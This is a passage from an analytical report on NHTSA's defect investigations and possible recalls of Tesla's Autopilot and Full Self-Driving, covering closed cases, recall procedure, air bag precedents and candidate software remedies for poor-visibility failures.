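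The earliest case followed a crash on 7 May 2016, when a Model S using Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. ODI opened the case in June, covering 43,781 cars, and closed it on 19 January 2017. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (NHTSA, 2017) reports that the agency tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track. Both avoided most of the staged rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a target crossing its path. None of the dozen other manufacturers ODI surveyed said its emergency braking was designed for crossing vehicles, so Tesla's system was no worse than theirs in this respect.

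ODI also looked at the driver, who hadn't braked or steered although the trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds. At the time, Autopilot showed a visual warning when it detected no hands on the wheel, then sounded two chimes, and began to slow the car 30 seconds after the first warning. In September 2016 Tesla began disabling Autopilot for the rest of the trip if the driver ignored the warnings. ODI cited this change when it closed the case.

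According to the same document, Autopilot worked on any type of road, including those Tesla's manual advised against, and the driver was responsible for deciding where to use it. ODI did not call this a defect in 2017, but by 2024, when it had hundreds of crashes to study, it treated this permissiveness as half of Autopilot's problem.

In its 2017 report, NHTSA also claimed that air bag crashes had fallen by almost 40% in cars with the Autopilot hardware after Tesla installed Autosteer. Quality Control Systems Corporation's *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) disputes that figure. A manufacturer can quote a favourable number from a closing report for years, even though nobody has tested it in court.

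The second closure concerned "phantom braking", in which a Tesla using cruise control, Autopilot or FSD suddenly slows for no visible reason. ODI opened the case in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026 (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). The investigation covered 695,000 cars, roughly 25,900 of which were the subject of reports to ODI or Tesla. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds and stayed in their lanes. ODI identified no collisions. Tesla had released two relevant updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

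Some of the fall in complaints may reflect fading publicity, since NHTSA noted that the earlier complaints had coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage. The absence of collisions is stronger evidence. The agency also noticed that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in 2021. It drew no conclusion about the cause, but the timing counts somewhat against the argument that removing radar would reduce false braking.

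In a third case, apparently about the feature that lets owners move a parked car remotely, Tesla released six software updates without a recall. The last, in November 2025, added object detections from a separate neural network. Electrek reported that ODI closed the case in 2026, citing "low incident occurrence and low incident severity".

ODI included a similar caveat each time, stating that closing the investigation is not a finding that no safety defect exists. A closure means only that ODI didn't think the evidence it had at the time warranted more work, and ODI can still open a new case.

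The visibility case would be harder to close on these grounds. ODI can't cite falling complaints, because it started with no owner complaints, and it can't easily call the hazard low when someone has died. It would need evidence from Tesla's tests, its own tests or the six recent incidents that the updated detection system works. Alternatively, ODI could find that competitors' cars give drivers no better warning in glare, and reason much as it did in 2017.

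### A recall that Tesla files

Tesla has to file a recall once it decides that FSD has a safety defect, whether its own engineers reached that view or ODI pressed for it. The duties are the same in both cases:

1. Tesla sends NHTSA a defect report within five business days. It describes the defect, the vehicles and the planned remedy.
2. Tesla notifies owners and dealers. Federal rules allow 60 days for the letters to owners, and an over-the-air remedy may already be in the cars by then.
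3. Tesla fixes the defect free of charge.
4. Tesla reports to NHTSA each quarter on how many vehicles have received the remedy.

Most recalls begin without any involvement from NHTSA. Manufacturers started 997 recalls of vehicles and equipment in the United States in 2025, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*. Of these, 88% came from the manufacturer alone and 12% followed an NHTSA investigation.

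ODI can press for a recall in private meetings, as it did over Autopilot in late 2023, or in a formal letter. A manufacturer that disagrees can still file a recall report and state its disagreement there.

Tesla can also file a recall report and then ask NHTSA to exempt it from notifying owners and fixing the cars. The Safety Act allows this if NHTSA decides that the problem is "inconsequential" to safety. Tesla tried this after a Canadian test found that the low beams on a Model 3 were too bright. It announced a recall in March 2024 and petitioned for an exemption a few weeks later. NHTSA denied the petition in the summer of 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Spent Two Years Calling Its Headlights Harmless*, and Tesla is now recalling 20,349 cars. The petition delayed the remedy by more than two years, and Tesla was still working on a fix when the recall became public.

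The headlights broke a federal standard, so the dispute was only about whether the violation mattered. Tesla would be unlikely to get an exemption for FSD, because it would be asking NHTSA to treat a defect that the agency associates with a fatal crash as inconsequential.

### A recall that NHTSA orders

If Tesla refuses to recall the cars, NHTSA can order it to do so. The agency normally starts with a recall request letter, which explains why it believes there is a defect and asks the manufacturer to act voluntarily. The letter is customary, but the formal process begins with an initial decision that a defect exists. The law then requires the agency to invite public comment and let the manufacturer dispute the decision, as NHTSA (2026) noted in a recent case. The agency can make a final decision and order a recall only after these steps.

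The process went very differently in two recent cases, both involving air bag inflators that explode and throw metal fragments at people in the car.

| Step | ARC inflators | DTN inflators |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Began in 2015 | Engineering analysis opened 21 October 2025 |
| Recall request | May 2023, refused | None mentioned in the decision |
| Initial decision | Announced 5 September 2023 | 2 April 2026 |
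| Chance to respond | Public meeting scheduled for 5 October 2023, and a 30-day comment period in 2024 | Written comments until 17 April 2026 |
| Final decision | None known | 29 April 2026 |

About 50 million US vehicles have air bag inflators made by ARC Automotive, a Tennessee company, or by another company under licence. NHTSA believes that welding byproducts can block a vent in the inflator, and pressure then builds until the metal canister bursts. According to CBT News, the agency believes the only way to find out which inflators will fail is in a crash.

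When NHTSA asked for a recall in 2023, it attributed at least seven injuries and two deaths since 2009 to ARC's airbag inflators. Fortune (2023) reported that ARC denied that there was a safety defect and said the demand was based on a hypothesis rather than technical conclusions. ARC also disputed the agency's authority.

NHTSA issued a longer, supplemental initial decision in 2024 and took more comments. On 18 December 2024, after considering the comments, it decided to investigate further and planned to send more questions to ARC, the car makers and the companies that assemble air bag modules, according to Fortune (2024). Claims Journal's *US Backs Off Effort to Recall About 50 Million Air Bag Parts* (2024) added that NHTSA might need another lengthy comment period before acting.

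The case still had no final decision in 2026, when Sidley wrote about the DTN order and described a 2024 inflator matter, evidently ARC's, as "still-pending." No later development was known by early December 2026, more than three and a half years after the recall request and about 11 years after the investigation began.

The ARC dispute resembles the one Tesla might have with NHTSA. Known failures are few compared with the number of products, and the agency relies heavily on an explanation of how the failure happens. A manufacturer willing to dispute that explanation can evidently delay a decision for years.

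The DTN case shows how quickly NHTSA can move when it meets little opposition. DTN is a Chinese company, and unknown importers had probably brought the inflators into the United States illegally. NHTSA skipped the preliminary evaluation, allowed 15 days for comments and ordered a recall 190 days after opening the engineering analysis. Sidley calls it the first recall order in decades.

NHTSA's *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators Contain a Safety Defect* relies on 12 ruptures, which killed ten people and severely injured two. DTN argued that poor installation or another component could have caused the ruptures, and that the inflators might be counterfeit. NHTSA answered that autopsy and police reports tied the injuries directly to the ruptured inflators, and that DTN had offered no evidence for any other cause. Every inflator of this kind known to have been in a crash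 had ruptured.

Tesla would be a much more difficult opponent than DTN. It holds the video and logs from crashes involving its cars, so it could offer an alternative explanation for each one. A driver's late reaction in glare is also a more plausible explanation than anything DTN proposed.

Fortune described the ARC hearing as a required step before a court case. But NHTSA seems to have ordered the DTN recall after receiving only written comments, so the law probably requires an opportunity to respond, not necessarily a hearing.

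An order may still not produce a recall, because if Tesla defied it, the government would have to sue and prove its case. The litigation over GM's 1980 X-cars ended in 1988, when many of the cars must already have been scrapped. FSD would go through dozens of versions in eight years, so the court might be ruling on software that no longer existed.

### What each side gains from a negotiated recall

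Even when NHTSA has gone as far as an initial decision, the usual result is a voluntary recall or another settlement, as Sidley notes.

A negotiated recall lets Tesla control the wording, propose its own remedy, and avoid an official finding that FSD is defective. Tesla had the same control over wording in the Autopilot filing. A contested case would make much more evidence public. NHTSA's supplemental decision about ARC ran to more than 21,000 words, and a similar document about FSD might describe each crash in detail and quote from "Radar Saves Us", though Tesla could still claim confidentiality for parts of it.

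Fighting a recall is also less worthwhile for Tesla than for ARC, because ARC would have to pay for tens of millions of physical parts, while Tesla might be able to comply with software it has largely written already. That would change if NHTSA insisted on new cameras or on limits that would make FSD much less useful.

If Tesla agrees to a voluntary recall, NHTSA gets a remedy into cars sooner and avoids the risk of losing in court. Avoiding that risk matters more in the visibility case than it did with Autopilot, because with only nine crashes, Tesla has ample grounds to dispute their causes. A defeat would also set a precedent that other manufacturers could use. But a voluntary recall gives NHTSA no ruling on what a driver assistance system must do when its cameras can't see, and the agency may have to accept a weaker remedy than it wanted. It had doubts about the Autopilot remedy within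 months.

Tesla has less reason to hurry than ODI. Tesla can keep selling FSD during the investigation, and each software update strengthens its argument that the alleged defect has already been fixed. ODI's main leverage is that it could issue an initial decision, but that leverage depends on the strength of the evidence it can publish.

### How often engineering analyses lead to recalls

There is no reliable published figure for the share of engineering analyses that end in a recall. The 12% in Sidley's article is instead the share of recalls that followed an investigation.

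Sidley doesn't give the number of completed investigations, which is needed to convert one figure into the other. About 120 recalls in 2025 followed an investigation. If each came from a different investigation, 80% of investigations would have led to a recall for a hypothetical total of 150, but only 30% for a hypothetical total of 400. Even with the real total, the calculation would be complicated, because the 12% may include recalls from preliminary evaluations and a single problem can produce several recalls. In October 2026, for example, ODI opened a query into six recalls connected to the same battery pack supplier.

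A proper estimate of how often engineering analyses lead to recalls would require checking the outcome of every analysis ODI opened over, say, ten years and counting those in which the manufacturer filed a recall for the alleged defect. NHTSA's database, which held 4,194 investigations of all kinds in early December 2026, should make this possible. But most of the cases would involve mechanical faults such as leaks and broken parts, so the estimate would be at best a rough guide to a dispute about image-classifying software.

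The Autopilot investigation appears to be the only completed engineering analysis of Tesla's driver assistance, and it ended in a recall. A recall is probably more likely now than before ODI upgraded the Full Self-Driving investigation, since ODI filters out weaker cases at the preliminary stage. But with only one completed case to go on, any precise percentage would be a guess.

Estimates of how long the analysis will take are also rough. Electrek says an engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months, so this one would end by September 2027, six months after ODI's one-year target.

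### The investigation of traffic violations

On 7 October 2025, ODI opened a separate preliminary evaluation of FSD, PE25012, into Teslas that break traffic laws with FSD engaged. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, none of them fatal, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

Most of the reports describe FSD either entering an intersection against a red light or steering into a lane meant for oncoming traffic, for instance during a turn or across a double yellow line. ODI had six reports of red-light crashes, and in at least some of them FSD had come to a complete stop before moving off. Several red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to ODI that the problem was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action to address the problem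 at that intersection.

NHTSA accepted in the same document that the driver of a Level 2 car remains fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. It is asking whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision". For example, a driver can watch a Tesla stop correctly at a red light and still have almost no time to react if it pulls away while the light is still red.

ODI sent Tesla its questions on 3 December 2025, with answers due on 19 January 2026. Tesla then got three partial extensions. In January, it told NHTSA that keyword searches for traffic violations had returned so many irrelevant results that it still had to review 8,313 records by hand. In February, the deadline for crash data such as video moved to 9 March (Electrek, 2026). NHTSA then gave Tesla until 13 April for one of the remaining answers because of the volume of data (NHTSA, 2026).

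As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that ODI had closed or upgraded the case. An upgrade would have appeared in NHTSA's database as a new engineering analysis, but none of the ten newest entries on 2 December, which went back to 23 October, involved Tesla. By then, the preliminary evaluation had been open for 421 days, well beyond ODI's eight-month target.

### Whether one recall could resolve both cases

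Tesla could probably combine the two problems in one recall report, but only if it described a defect broad enough to cover both. It did this in the Autopilot recall, after ODI had found inattentive drivers, slippery roads and accidentally cancelled steering. Tesla covered all three with a single defect, which was that the controls might not prevent misuse.

An equivalent for FSD might be that the system doesn't give drivers enough warning to supervise it. That wording fits the visibility case well but traffic violations less well, because a car that could warn its driver before running a red light could stop instead. To fix the violations, Tesla would have to change how FSD recognises signals and lanes or decides when to go, which is a different part of the software from the one at issue in the visibility case.

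Tesla could release the changes for both investigations in a single over-the-air update, but ODI would decide separately for each investigation whether the remedy addressed the problem. If Tesla recalled FSD over visibility alone, ODI could close the engineering analysis and continue PE25012.

Tesla has some reason to prefer a single recall covering both investigations, since it would mean one set of letters to owners and one round of bad publicity. But the visibility investigation is a full stage ahead, and waiting for the other would leave the alleged defect in the cars for longer. Filing two recalls would take longer to resolve everything but would be better for drivers who encounter fog in the meantime.

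### NHTSA's record on Tesla in 2025 and 2026

Only some of NHTSA's recent decisions have favored Tesla. The agency, whose administrator is Jonathan Morrison, loosened its crash reporting rules in June 2025 but declined to exempt Level 2 systems from them. Between August 2025 and March 2026, ODI began auditing Tesla's late reports, opened the traffic-violation case and upgraded the visibility case.

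NHTSA has also looked at other Tesla products. Carscoops mentions an investigation of 1.2 million Teslas, opened after more than 150 complaints about front suspensions. The petition about Robotaxis speeding in school zones, which ODI began reviewing in October 2026, concerns only about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

NHTSA also decided in Tesla's favour in other cases. Besides closing the cases about phantom braking and the remote feature, it rejected a petition about sudden acceleration that involved an estimated 2.2 million Teslas. Lee-Jones (2026) reported on 5 December, in *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*, that the agency had found no evidence that the alleged electronic flaw caused the incidents it reviewed.

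ODI seems to have judged each case on its evidence rather than being consistently lenient or severe. It closed cases in which it had found no collisions or only minor incidents, and pursued those with injuries or a death. It often granted Tesla extensions, but with stated reasons.

In a letter to Morrison on 16 June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) argued that Tesla's use of misleading statistics had exposed "dangerous gaps" in the safety data NHTSA collects. ODI has much the same problem in the visibility case, because opening an investigation does not by itself provide the mileage and crash figures needed to reach a conclusion.

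The investigations also reveal little about how NHTSA's leaders would respond if Tesla refused a recall. Tanya Topka, the head of ODI, approved both the upgrade of the visibility case and the closure of the phantom braking case, but a recall order comes from higher up, under authority delegated to the administrator. The DTN order shows that the current leaders will use that power against a company with little presence in the United States. They haven't yet had to decide whether to use it against Tesla, and no public statement by Morrison about the visibility case was known as of early December 2026.

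## What a software recall would have to change

If Tesla recalls FSD over poor visibility, most owners will probably get the remedy without leaving home. The law doesn't require owners to bring a recalled car in for service. Under the U.S. Code, the manufacturer can choose to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price. Repairs aren't limited to physical parts, so a software update qualifies if it fixes the defect.

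### What the label adds

Tesla could send the same code to the same cars as an ordinary update or as a recall remedy. With an ordinary update, it can explain as much or as little as it likes in the release notes. A recall requires the public defect report, owner notices and quarterly progress reports described earlier, and it has other consequences:

- The notice to owners must include a clear description of the defect and an evaluation of the risk, under the U.S. Code. NHTSA can order further notices if too few cars get the remedy.
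- NHTSA publishes the share of cars that have received the remedy.
- Tesla can't sell a car with the reported defect until it has fixed that car, as NHTSA reminded the company in 2022.
- NHTSA can hold a hearing on whether the remedy meets the legal requirements. If it doesn't, the agency must order Tesla to take specified action.

NHTSA's power to order specified action would matter a lot for FSD. If Tesla released an ordinary visibility update that didn't work, NHTSA would still have to prove that a defect existed. After a recall, Tesla would already have reported a defect, and the dispute would be about whether Tesla's remedy had fixed it.

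Getting a software fix to the cars is unlikely to be the problem. Tesla's 2022 and 2023 recalls of FSD reached 100% and 96.5% completion, according to two pages on a recall-tracking site, *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign* and *Full self-driving software may cause crash*. By comparison, only 60% of the vehicles that major manufacturers recalled between 2014 and 2018 had received the remedy by the fifth quarter, according to NHTSA.

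### The emergency-light update of 2021

In late September 2021, about six weeks after ODI opened its Autopilot investigation, Tesla sent some cars an update to help them detect emergency lights in the dark, but didn't file a recall. On 12 October NHTSA (2021) told the company that it must file a recall notice whenever an over-the-air update reduces the danger from a safety defect.

NHTSA asked which incidents had prompted the update, which models had received it and why any car couldn't accept it. It also asked whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash under investigation, and whether Tesla would file a recall and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds. Critics already suspected Tesla of avoiding recalls. TechYes' *Safety regulator wants info on Tesla’s FSD beta, ‘safety score’ evaluation* reports that the company had labelled some mechanical fixes "goodwill"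 repairs.

NHTSA's rule applies only if there is a defect, so Tesla could argue that it had improved a system that was already good enough. This argument has some merit, because if every safety improvement amounted to admitting a defect, manufacturers would have a reason to delay improvements. But if a manufacturer could avoid a recall just by calling a fix an improvement, owners might never learn that their cars had been dangerous. The reason for an update is useful evidence, since an update that engineers wrote to prevent a repeat of a particular crash looks much more like a remedy than one that came out of routine development.

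Tesla's Autopilot recall two years later concerned checks on drivers, so it didn't settle whether the emergency-light update should have been a recall.

In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla the same question about FSD. For each change related to the alleged visibility defect, Tesla must state whether it intends to file a recall and, if not, why. This is awkward for Tesla because it began developing one such change the day after it reported a fatal crash. Tesla could still say that the change improved an already adequate system. ODI did close the phantom braking case after updates that Tesla hadn't filed as recalls, though nobody had died in that case.

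NHTSA also asked about changes planned for the next 120 days. That period runs from the extended deadline of 23 September to 21 January 2027, so it includes November, when Tesla began releasing FSD version 15. Tesla's announcement, published in Chinese in Sina's *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍* (2026), says the new version controls its speed more naturally in bad weather. If that change affects how FSD drives in fog, Tesla should have described it to NHTSA. Tesla also claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers, but Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company didn't give the baseline, so we can't tell from this claim whether version 15 fixes the visibility problem.

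### The recalls of 2022 and 2023

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because FSD Beta could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph, as Tesla had designed it to do. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop, including that the driver had enabled the feature and that the car detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby.

FSD Beta's "rolling stop" feature had been in use for 15 months when Tesla met NHTSA about it on 10 and 19 January. The next day, Tesla decided on a recall to disable the feature. Its owner page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, describes the recall as "proactively issued", although it followed those two meetings. Tesla knew of no crashes, and Insurance Journal quotes Musk as saying that "there were no safety issues".

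Another of the seven conditions was "sufficient visibility" as the car approached the intersection. Tesla may have meant an unobstructed view of the side roads rather than clear air. Either way, by 2020 Tesla had written software that blocked a manoeuvre when the car couldn't see well enough.

The second recall, in February 2023, covered 362,758 cars. NHTSA told Tesla on 25 January that it had concerns about FSD Beta in four situations and asked for a recall. Tesla agreed 13 days later, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. The changes in the table come from Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*.

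| Behaviour | What Tesla changed |
|---|---|
| Driving through some intersections on a yellow light that was about to turn red | The software weighs how hard the car would have to brake against how far it would get before the light turned red |
| Stopping too briefly at some stop signs | The car slows more noticeably as it approaches |
| Adjusting its speed poorly when the limit changes | The car responds earlier to speed limit signs, and drivers can no longer set a fixed number of mph above the limit, only a percentage |
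| Going straight on from a turn-only lane | The car treats this as a lane change and signals |

The 2022 remedy removed a feature and was easy to check, because the car either stopped or it didn't. The 2023 remedy adjusted how FSD made decisions, and the release notes describe "more natural and human-like" handling of yellow lights without giving any figures. After that remedy, FSD could still go straight from a turn lane as long as it signalled. In October 2025 ODI opened its investigation of traffic violations, which include running red lights. This doesn't prove that the 2023 remedy failed, since the violations are mostly different and the software had changed substantially. Like the 2023 remedy, a visibility remedy would probably adjust FSD's behaviour rather than remove a feature, so it would be just as hard to check without measurements.

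### Candidate remedies

Neither Tesla nor NHTSA has publicly proposed a recall remedy for the visibility case, but the agency's questions and Tesla's existing software suggest several.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower detection threshold | FSD doesn't recognise that its view is poor | More false alarms, unless the classifier also improves | Count misses and false alarms on new recordings, separately for glare, fog and dust |
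| Earlier alerts | The alert comes only just before the crash | Alerts about glare or dust that would have cleared in a moment | Measure the time between the alert and the last point at which the driver can brake |
| Restored chime | The driver doesn't notice the alert | Annoyance, and drivers who learn to ignore the sound | Compare takeover times with and without it |
| Slowing down | FSD drives too fast for the distance it can see | Longer journeys and a risk of being hit from behind | Check that the car can stop for a dummy vehicle in fog and glare |
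| Refusing to engage | FSD operates where it can't work reliably | Lost use, including in good visibility | Count correct refusals in fog and glare, and false ones in clear weather |
| Clearer owner information | Drivers don't know FSD's limits or that they have to intervene | Probably some lost sales and use | Test what owners understand, and whether they take over sooner |

Most of these remedies, such as sounding a chime, slowing down or refusing to engage, work only if the software detects the poor visibility. Tesla would first have to improve detection or find a trigger that doesn't rely on the cameras. For glare, the car could use the time, its location and its heading to calculate whether a low sun is straight ahead. This would sometimes make it too cautious on cloudy evenings, but it would let the car respond to glare that the classifier missed.

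Unlike an alert, slowing down helps even if the driver reacts late or not at all. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a driver who can see 100 metres ahead can stop in time from up to about 63 mph, but one who can see only 40 metres ahead can do so only from about 34 mph or less. Driving ten foggy miles at 45 mph instead of 65 adds only about four minutes. The risk of being hit from behind is a more serious drawback if other drivers don't slow down too, so FSD would have to slow down gradually where it could.

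Tesla already has some of the software a recall would need. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13.2.9 performs better in rainy conditions, UPLs* (2025) describes a drive in a downpour during which the screen showed "Maximum speed limited – Poor road conditions detected". The usual "FSD degraded" message didn't appear, so FSD can apparently limit its speed without that warning. It isn't clear whether FSD also limits its speed in glare or dust.

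A recall might not require FSD to slow down. NHTSA's original description of the problem would have covered driving too fast, but the current one mentions only detection and warnings. If Tesla used similar wording in a recall report, it could argue that better warnings were enough.

Preventing FSD from engaging in bad weather could make it unavailable for much longer than the bad weather lasts. In the earlier example of 10,000 minutes of driving, the sensitive threshold would make FSD unavailable for 244 minutes, even though the view would be good enough in 199 of them. If the car was already moving, FSD would also have to warn the driver and slow down before handing over control.

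Tesla has also begun to link its checks on drivers to camera visibility, which "can lead to increased attention monitoring sensitivity", according to Tesla's release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9*. This should help drivers who look away, but those already watching the road would still need an alert that explains the problem.

Better owner information is cheap but probably the weakest remedy on its own, because drivers who know that glare can blind the cameras still need to know when it has. A recall letter also goes only to the registered owner, so Tesla should put the same information on the car's screen for anyone who borrows it. Tesla could also help by correcting its posts about driving in "whiteout conditions".

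The best remedy looks like better detection of poor visibility and automatic slowing, with a chime when the cameras suddenly lose their view. Tesla might reasonably object that a poor detector would make FSD irritating to use, which is a good reason to test it thoroughly before release.

### How Tesla could show that a remedy works

Crash counts won't settle whether the remedy works. Suppose Tesla compares cars with and without the remedy over the same number of miles in poor visibility, and the remedy halves crashes. Tesla would need about 70 crashes across the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. ODI has nine crashes, so a fall to zero over the following year could easily be due to chance.

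Tesla could measure missed warnings instead, because they should be far more common than crashes. It can replay old recordings through the new software, including those from the nine crashes and the six recent incidents. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 1% of cases, Tesla would need about 300 independent trials with no misses for each of glare, fog and dust. The trials would have to vary, since 300 drives down one road on one evening would mostly test the same conditions.

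Replays can't show how drivers respond to the chime, so testing it requires people. If takeover times typically vary by about a second between drivers, Tesla would need around 80 drivers with the chime and 80 without it to have a good chance of detecting a 0.45-second benefit. The drivers should be ordinary owners who don't know when the alert is coming.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard for European authorities, already includes tests on fixed routes in six cities. Tesla could run a similar test for NHTSA by driving the same westbound roads at sunset with the old and new software. NHTSA's test centre could then repeat some of the drives, as it repeated checks on the Autopilot remedy.

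Tesla would have to keep testing after a visibility recall was complete. In 2023, it promised that its remedy would carry over to every later release with FSD Beta. That promise is harder to keep for a neural network than for a feature that Tesla has switched off, because retraining can make the network better at one task and worse at another. According to Sina, version 15 upgrades every part of the driving network. Tesla would need to rerun the glare, fog and dust tests before each release of that size, and NHTSA could ask for the results.

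### Older computers and cameras

A recall would have to cover every car with the defect, but some older cars may not be able to run the best fix. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it said it would look into the "scope of compatible vehicles" for the updated detection system. Neither that scope nor a list of the hardware that can use photon counting is public.

Some evidence suggests that older cars can use a form of photon counting. Release notes from December 2022, reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla owners test FSD Beta 10.69.25 during the cold Christmas holidays*, describe an object detector that used "photon count video streams", with special emphasis on low visibility. Tesla was still installing Hardware 3 then, so Hardware 3 could presumably run the detector. But the Arizona crash happened 11 months later and involved a 2021 car. If the car was running that software version or a newer one,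 which seems likely but hasn't been publicly confirmed, photon counting didn't prevent the crash. The version Musk described in 2025 may be better, but it may also need newer hardware.

*Tesla FSD v15 startet* (Schock, 2026) reports that Tesla's newest software, version 15, initially went only to newer Model Ys in the United States and Canada. The limited release may just be a cautious start, but if the visibility fix depended on version 15, older cars would have to wait for that version or get a different fix.

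Tesla could legitimately give older cars a different fix. A chime or a lower speed limit needs very little computing power, and Tesla could make FSD unavailable in glare on cars whose cameras can't handle it. FSD would then be more restricted on older cars than on newer ones, but both would be safer than before.

If Tesla chose to repair the cars and couldn't do so adequately within a reasonable time, the U.S. Code would require it to replace them or refund their price, less depreciation. Failing to repair a car within 60 days after the owner presents it counts as initial evidence that the manufacturer has taken too long. This rule is hard to apply to over-the-air updates, because owners don't present their cars to receive them. The right to a free remedy ends 15 years after the first purchase, so it should cover even the oldest cars in the investigation until about 2030.

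Tesla is very unlikely to buy back hundreds of thousands of cars. It could disable FSD on the cars it couldn't fix, as it disabled rolling stops, and argue that this removed the defect. It is less clear whether Tesla would owe those owners the price of FSD. The law allows a manufacturer to refund the price of defective "replacement equipment", and NHTSA treats driver assistance systems as motor vehicle equipment. But a court might regard FSD as part of the car, especially if the owner bought them together, and there is even less guidance in the rules on monthly subscriptions.

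Critics of Tesla's camera-only design also suggest adding radar, which NHTSA has not proposed. Tesla would have to install the sensor in each car by hand and retrain its software to use it. At an assumed $500 each, equipping all 3.2 million cars would cost about $1.6 billion. The law lets the manufacturer choose the remedy, so NHTSA would probably need strong evidence that a software remedy had failed before it could insist on new hardware. Even then, Tesla could instead stop FSD from operating in conditions its cameras can't handle, which would cost far less than radar.
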